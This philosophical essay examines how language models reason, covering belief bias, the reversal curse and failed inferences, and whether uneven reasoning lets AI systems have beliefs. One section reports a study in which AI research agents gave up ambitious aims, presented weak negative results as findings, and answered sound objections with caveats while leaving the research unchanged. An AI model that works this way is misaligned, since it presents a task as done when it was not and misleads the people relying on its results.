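What an argument is about can affect whether a model accepts it. Compare these two:

- All fish can swim. Salmon can swim. So salmon are fish.
- All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can fly.

The first is invalid, as you can see by replacing salmon with dolphins, but its conclusion is true. The second is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. People too often accept arguments of the first kind and reject arguments of the second, which psychologists call belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same bias in most of the models it tested, which did better when logic agreed with common sense.

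The effect also occurs outside syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that other researchers have found it in Wason's selection task, and that Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) found it across various rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if".

A biased model may still have the rule. If a model judged arguments only by whether it believed the conclusion, it would get every one right when logic and belief agreed and every one wrong when they conflicted. A model that scores 95% when they agree and 75% when they conflict must be responding to the form of the argument, though the content still lowers its accuracy by 20 points.

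Research on what happens inside the models supports the same conclusion. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. This makes belief bias look like a limit on performance, though an unusual one because, unlike tiredness, the interference is a lasting part of how the model works.

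The *UFAL-CUNI* system removes the interference by dividing the work. One part translates the argument into logical notation, and the theorem prover Prover9 then uses resolution to decide whether it is valid. Beliefs about whales can't affect this step, but the system can still go wrong if the translation is bad.

Reasoning models may have less of this bias than the models in these studies. The reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested accepted absurd "if" statements nearly every time textbook logic allowed it, so believability had little effect on their answers in those cases.

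### Proofs that nobody had found

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how, in October 2026, a model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, holds in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows.

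In Lean, an "if" statement is a function that turns a proof of its first half into a proof of its second half, so using one is modus ponens. A long Lean proof does this many times, but the model may not have taken every step itself, because Lean has tools that fill in routine steps automatically. Just as the proof about dolphins had lines that few people think of, a Lean proof may contain steps that its author never considered. Still, a system that could not follow an "if" statement to its conclusion would have had little chance of finding such a proof.

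In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The result bears on consistency checking, the task that Cherniak's ideal computer could not complete. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to check sets of statements in a certain simple form for consistency must grow exponentially with the number of simple statements they contain. The refutation does not provide a method that is quick in every case, so a finite reasoner still cannot achieve perfect consistency.

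The models fail on most of the hard problems they attempt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed an earlier release in which OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems. The model produced results on 372, or about 9%, and 63% of these were full solutions. We can learn very little from the other 3,600 or so about which rules the model lacks, because mathematicians had failed to solve them too, and some may have no solution that anyone could write down.

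### Carrying out an inference and choosing one

A program that checks each step helps explain how a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes can produce a very long proof. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right, its mistakes are independent, and a proof needs 1,000 steps. The chance of finishing without a mistake is about 4 in 100,000. If the program checks each step and the model retries any that fail, the model will finish the proof after about 1,010 tries at individual steps, on average. Developers can also use checkable answers in training by rewarding a model for correct ones.

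Many tasks have no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI systems achieve on tasks where success is easy to verify and what they achieve on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). That study took the main questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model usage. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

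The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

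An agent that reads a sound objection to its experiment and does not redesign the experiment has failed to draw a useful conclusion from a premise it had read. It is hard to believe that the agent lacked modus ponens, since it wrote and corrected working programs all week. Cherniak's distinction between choosing useful inferences and carrying them out fits better, since these agents were much better at carrying them out. The distinction is not clean, because finding a proof also requires choosing useful steps from among endless sound but useless ones. In mathematics, though, a bad choice is usually easy to notice because the proof does not go through.

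Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same kinds of mistakes. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

### Do models and people find the same inferences hard?

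Language models and people make some of the same reasoning errors. Both have more trouble with arguments whose conclusions conflict with what they believe, and both do badly on at least some versions of the selection task when the content is unhelpful. Models might pick up human habits of reasoning, along with facts, from human writing. But the same errors could also arise because any reasoner that relies heavily on what it knows will tend to use that knowledge where it doesn't apply.

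AI systems can miss inferences that people normally make. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was, but GPT-3 could not make the corresponding inference from the facts it had learned. People may also have some form of this limitation, known as the reversal curse. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues left the question open.

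Scores no longer show whether modus ponens or modus tollens is harder for AI models. A model that gets everything right on both may still need more effort for one than the other. Researchers could check this by measuring how much a reasoning model writes before it answers, much as they measure how long people take.

GPT-3 and the model behind the proof of the local smoothing conjecture are different systems, built years apart, and nobody has shown that the later model lacks any elementary rule. GPT-3's failure and the proof therefore don't show that AI systems resemble Evnine's creature, which does advanced logic but cannot infer "A" from "A and B". Elementary failures like GPT-3's have mostly disappeared as advanced abilities have arrived. We would expect this if hard inferences were chains of easy ones, but also if the same training improved both.

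Further training can change which inferences a model accepts. Two of the Qwen3 models that Ozeki and colleagues tested started out as the same model, and Alibaba then trained one for reasoning. On inferences that are valid in textbook logic but odd in ordinary speech, the reasoning version gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time and the other version 66.7%. When instructed to use strict formal logic, both gave the textbook answer more than 97% of the time on problems where the textbook and everyday answers differ. The two models therefore differ more in which inferences they make without being instructed to than in which ones they can make.

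## What can we say an AI system believes if its reasoning is uneven?

If a colleague believes the meeting is on Thursday, we expect her to turn up on Thursday, make other plans for Wednesday and correct anyone who says the meeting is on Friday. We expect this without checking because we know which conclusions people find easy. Cherniak calls this knowledge a theory of feasible inferences, but it is about human beings. An AI system may find different conclusions easy, so an observer who attributes a belief to it may be wrong about what it will conclude or do.

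An observer may wrongly expect an AI system that knows something to draw the same inferences from it that a person would. Suppose a firm wants to know whether its AI system has learned a secret, that Project Heron is a plan to buy a rival called Marsh. Staff ask what the plan to buy Marsh is called, and the system can't say. A person who couldn't answer would almost certainly not know the secret, so the firm lets customers use the system. Then a customer asks what Project Heron is, and the system answers correctly.

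An observer may also expect too little of an AI system. Suppose a hospital removes the names from ten thousand patient records before giving them to the system. A clerk who read them all would be very unlikely to identify any patient, because that would mean connecting details from many different files. A system that is good at making such connections might identify dozens.

Suppose an AI system learned in training that Rosa is Leo's mother. It correctly answers "Who is Leo's mother?" with "Rosa", but it can't answer "Who is Rosa's child?", although Leo is her only child. Like GPT-4 in the reversal experiments, it can reverse the fact when the fact is in the prompt. We can compare the main theories of belief by asking whether, on each one, this system believes that Rosa is Leo's mother.

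People are sometimes in the same position. Jack could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in her apartment, and nobody would conclude that he had no belief about where she lived. Hoek's theory that beliefs answer questions explains how this can happen. "Is Leo Rosa's child?" is part of the question "Who is Leo's mother?", so a minimally rational believer who can answer the second can also answer the first. "Who are Rosa's children?" is not part of that question, because someone can know who Leo's mother is without knowing whether she has other children. On this theory, the system can believe that Rosa is Leo's mother and still fail to name Rosa's child, but it should say yes if asked whether Leo is her child.

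### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, very simple creatures could have them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a version from Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

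Suppose the system can send email, and its user asks it to wish Leo's mother a happy birthday. It writes to Rosa, as Stalnaker's account predicts if it believes that Rosa is Leo's mother. Then the user asks it to tell Rosa's child that Rosa is in hospital, and it replies that it doesn't know of a child. If Rosa is Leo's mother, writing to Leo would do what the user wants, so this time the system does not act as a believer should.

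According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists like Dennett hold that a thing has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. So a thermometer doesn't believe the room is warm just because its behaviour fits that hypothesis. In Leo's case, a good rival explanation is that training taught the system to produce "Rosa" after words about Leo's mother, but not "Leo" after words about Rosa's child. This predicts both the right answer and the failure, whereas the belief predicts only the right answer.

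If those two answers were all the evidence, an interpretationist should prefer the rival. But the rival does not so easily explain why the system wrote to Rosa, and it does not explain why the system says that Leo's mother is over seventy after reading that Rosa was born in 1950. The more the system uses the fact, the better the belief explains its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that all viable interpretationist theories attribute beliefs and desires to language agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to plan and act.

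Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure. They think instability is the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models, since a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. They consider two replies to this problem. They also mention the reversal curse among the evidence against language models, and suggest that such results may involve representations that are present but depend heavily on context.

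One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation. This can explain why a system contradicts on Tuesday what it said on Monday. It explains the Leo case less well, because a user can ask both questions in one conversation. The order should then matter, since the system fails if asked about Rosa's child first, but if asked about Leo's mother first, it can use that answer, now part of the prompt, to identify Rosa's child.

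The other reply is that the system has stable beliefs but does not always state them, perhaps to please the user. But concealment poorly explains GPT-3's failure with reversed facts, since those facts were about invented people and it had no reason to hide them.

By contrast, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). Goldstein and Levinstein report that Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions. On this view, the system believes that Rosa is Leo's mother because it can tell us so, and its failure with the other question is a gap of the kind people also have. The phrase "on par with humans" might lead a user to expect a human pattern of gaps, but Cappelen and Dever need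 not accept this, since they think traditional philosophy of language and mind already relies too much on assumptions about humans.

### Looking for the belief inside the system

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Researchers can, however, see every number the model computes. They can train a probe, a separate program that reads some of these numbers and tries to tell whether the model represents a sentence as true. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes to look for belief-like states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found one:

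- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It should be roughly consistent, give the same verdict on different wordings of the same fact, and work for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use.** The model should use it as a belief when working out what to say.

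All four are matters of degree. Accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they tested another team's probes. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not", so the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

Leo's case is mainly a test of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, because they describe the same state of affairs. "Rosa is Leo's mother" and "Leo is Rosa's child" are almost as close in meaning. If a probe found that the system represented both as true, its belief would be coherent, even though it couldn't produce Leo's name when given Rosa's. If it represented only the first as true, it would be incoherent about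 this family. That would not rule out belief, since Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect perfect coherence from models or people.

Researchers could test whether the system uses its internal representation of "Rosa is Leo's mother" by changing it from true to false. If the system then stopped writing to Rosa when a user mentioned Leo's mother, the representation would be guiding what the system did.

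Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar experiment. Researchers altered a language model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is a sensible conclusion from the new "fact". But it did not complete the words "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the proposition.

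Examining an AI system's internals may not settle what it believes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the tools for identifying beliefs this way have problems even in paradigm cases, and that researchers also need evidence from behaviour.

### Between believing and not believing

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the question about Leo may have no yes-or-no answer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and draw conclusions. Someone may have enough of the pattern that we would be wrong to deny they have the belief, but not enough for us to say without qualification that they do.

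Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, which AI systems may lack. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. The table applies his conditions for a language model's belief* to the fact that Rosa is Leo's mother.

| Condition | The system in Leo's case |
|---|---|
| It consistently states the fact when someone asks directly | Only if the question starts from Leo |
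| It frequently states the fact when it is relevant to something else | Probably, if the subject is Leo |
| It rarely denies the fact or what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know it | Depends on how it fails |
| It commonly draws straightforward conclusions that matter to what it is about to say | Draws some and misses others |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence | Yes, since it fails in a regular way |

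The third condition depends on what the system says when it fails to name Rosa's child, a detail that the other theories leave out. The system might say that it doesn't know, give a wrong name, or say that Rosa has no children. The last answer is the worst because it contradicts the fact that the system otherwise gets right.

Words like "frequently" and "commonly" mean that no single conclusion is required. On this account, a system that reasons unevenly is an in-between case, and what to call it depends on the purpose. Schwitzgebel says an attribution need only be good enough "for the purposes at hand".

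In March 2025 he found that models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its first answer was iron. It then listed the elements in order and gave cobalt as the answer, without withdrawing the first. Stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the example shows why he asks for more than one right answer. He acknowledged that models were already very stable about common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France.

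Chalmers also suggests that unstable answers may be cases of in-between believing. He thinks "belief" covers several notions, so disputes about which of them is *really* belief are partly verbal. Researchers can instead speak of what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind and include a thermostat's representation of the temperature. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer.

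Terms such as "quasi-believes" let researchers study AI systems without first deciding whether those systems have minds, but they do not solve the problem of uneven reasoning. Someone told that a system quasi-believes that Rosa is Leo's mother will still expect it to be able to name Rosa's child.

### Reasons to deny that the system has beliefs

Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more like humans than they are. Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences of words. On this view, the model has no belief that Rosa is Leo's mother. "Rosa" is a likely continuation of "Leo's mother is", but "Leo" is not a likely continuation of "Rosa's child is".

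Herrmann and Levinstein answer that we can't tell how a system earns a reward just from knowing what training rewards. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and people still developed true beliefs about many things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict words. That is a good reply to the general argument, but it doesn't show that the system keeps track of the truth about Leo.

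Another sceptical argument is that models only memorise answers. Goldstein and Levinstein point to a model that did more than memorise when it learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it got every training example right and did badly on new ones, but later it learned a general method and solved those too. But a system with a general method for sums may still have memorised the fact about Leo, and its failure with the reversed question suggests that it has. Memorising the fact does not rule out believing it, because people memorise much of what they believe.

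A third argument comes from Grace Helton, who holds that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence. Suppose a user shows the system records proving that Leo's mother is really Clara. It answers "Clara" for the rest of the conversation but "Rosa" again in the next one, because its weights have not changed. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the system did change its mind within the conversation, but they allow that Helton's argument might still show that what the weights store is not belief. Leo's case would then be less puzzling, because the fact that the system can use in only one direction is the stored one, which would not be a belief. The system can use the fact in the prompt, which could be a belief, in both directions.

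DeVita objects to interpretationism in particular, arguing that it produces coherent stories about what AI systems do but attributes too many mental states to them. For example, "It wrote to Rosa because it believed she was Leo's mother" is coherent but would mislead anyone who then asked about Rosa's child.

### Does the system meet the minimal inference condition?

The system can miss the inference from Rosa to Leo and still meet Cherniak's condition if it makes enough other useful inferences. But the condition applies to the system's beliefs as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether the system has this particular belief.

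A natural extension is to require a believer to make some of the useful inferences that depend on each of its beliefs. This may be too strict for people, who have many beliefs they don't use, unless it is enough that they would make such an inference if it became useful. If the system can only answer "Rosa" to one question, it fails this requirement, as does a person who agrees that it is raining but does nothing else with that fact. If the system also writes to Rosa and works out that Leo's mother is over seventy, it meets the requirement despite the missing inference.

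Cherniak's condition also depends on the believer's desires. If a chatbot wants nothing, no inference is useful to it, so it cannot meet the condition however well it reasons. One could say that an AI agent's instructions give it a goal, such as telling Rosa's child that she is in hospital. Goldstein and Levinstein count this dependence among the reasons for doubt, because it makes the agent's supposed desires "parasitic" on what the user asked for. People also take on goals from their employers, but they have goals of their own.

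Chalmers makes a stronger demand. He thinks that part of what it is for a system to have beliefs and desires is, plausibly, that it acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. This connection between belief and action would be compulsory, unlike the step from Rosa to Leo. A defender of the core view could therefore accept everything in Leo's case and still look for a compulsory inference here.

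### What each description costs

Suppose an observer has to predict the system's answers about 100 mothers and their only children. The system always names the mother correctly when given the child, but it names only 33 of the children when given the mother, the same rate GPT-4 achieved with celebrities.

| What the observer assumes | Wrong predictions about mothers | Wrong predictions about children | Total out of 200 |
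|---|---|---|---|
| It has no beliefs about these families and will get every answer wrong | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| It believes these facts and can use them as a person would | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| It can go from child to mother but not back | 0 | 33 | 33 |

An observer who withdraws the belief and puts nothing in its place loses the predictions it supported. A sceptic can do much better by citing learned associations between words, which predict the same answers as the third row. But the sceptic then needs further associations to explain the birthday message and the remark about Rosa's age, whereas a single belief would explain both.

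The observer can describe the third row in terms of belief in several ways. One is to narrow the content, so that the system believes something about Leo but not the corresponding thing about Rosa. This narrower belief is hard to report. "Leo's mother is Rosa" cannot be true unless Leo is Rosa's child, so anyone who hears the sentence will expect the system to know both. Chalmers allows that an AI system may have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses, and that describing them may require new notation.

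Another way is to call the belief fragmented and list the tasks for which the system can use it, as Elga and Rayo did for Jack. This is more exact, but someone has to test each kind of task, and the results may go out of date if developers train the system further. Chalmers wants researchers to build systems for "thought logging", which would list an AI system's beliefs and goals as they change. He mentions a format from David Lewis that records what someone believes, how strongly and when. The format doesn't record the tasks in which they can use the belief, so a log would list Rosa as Leo's mother without showing that the system might fail on the other question.

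The observer can also ascribe to the system the ordinary belief that Rosa is Leo's mother, but warn people not to expect it to find Leo if they start from Rosa. Of the three options, this is the easiest to say and understand, and it works well while there are few exceptions. With hundreds of exceptions, the belief would predict very little. People could also forget the warning as easily as Schwitzgebel expects them to forget the asterisk in "belief*".

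Some wrong predictions matter more than others, and a count of them does not show this. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps nurses and knows that a patient's pills are in the second drawer. If a nurse wrongly assumes that it doesn't know, she wastes a few minutes looking for them. In another case, she wants to empty the drawer and asks the robot what is in it. The robot can say where the pills are if asked about them, but it can't use that belief to answer a question about the drawer, so it says it knows of nothing there. If she expects it to use its belief as a colleague would, she may throw the pills away. She could have tested the robot first by asking what was in a drawer whose contents she already knew, or asked it where the patient's pills were.
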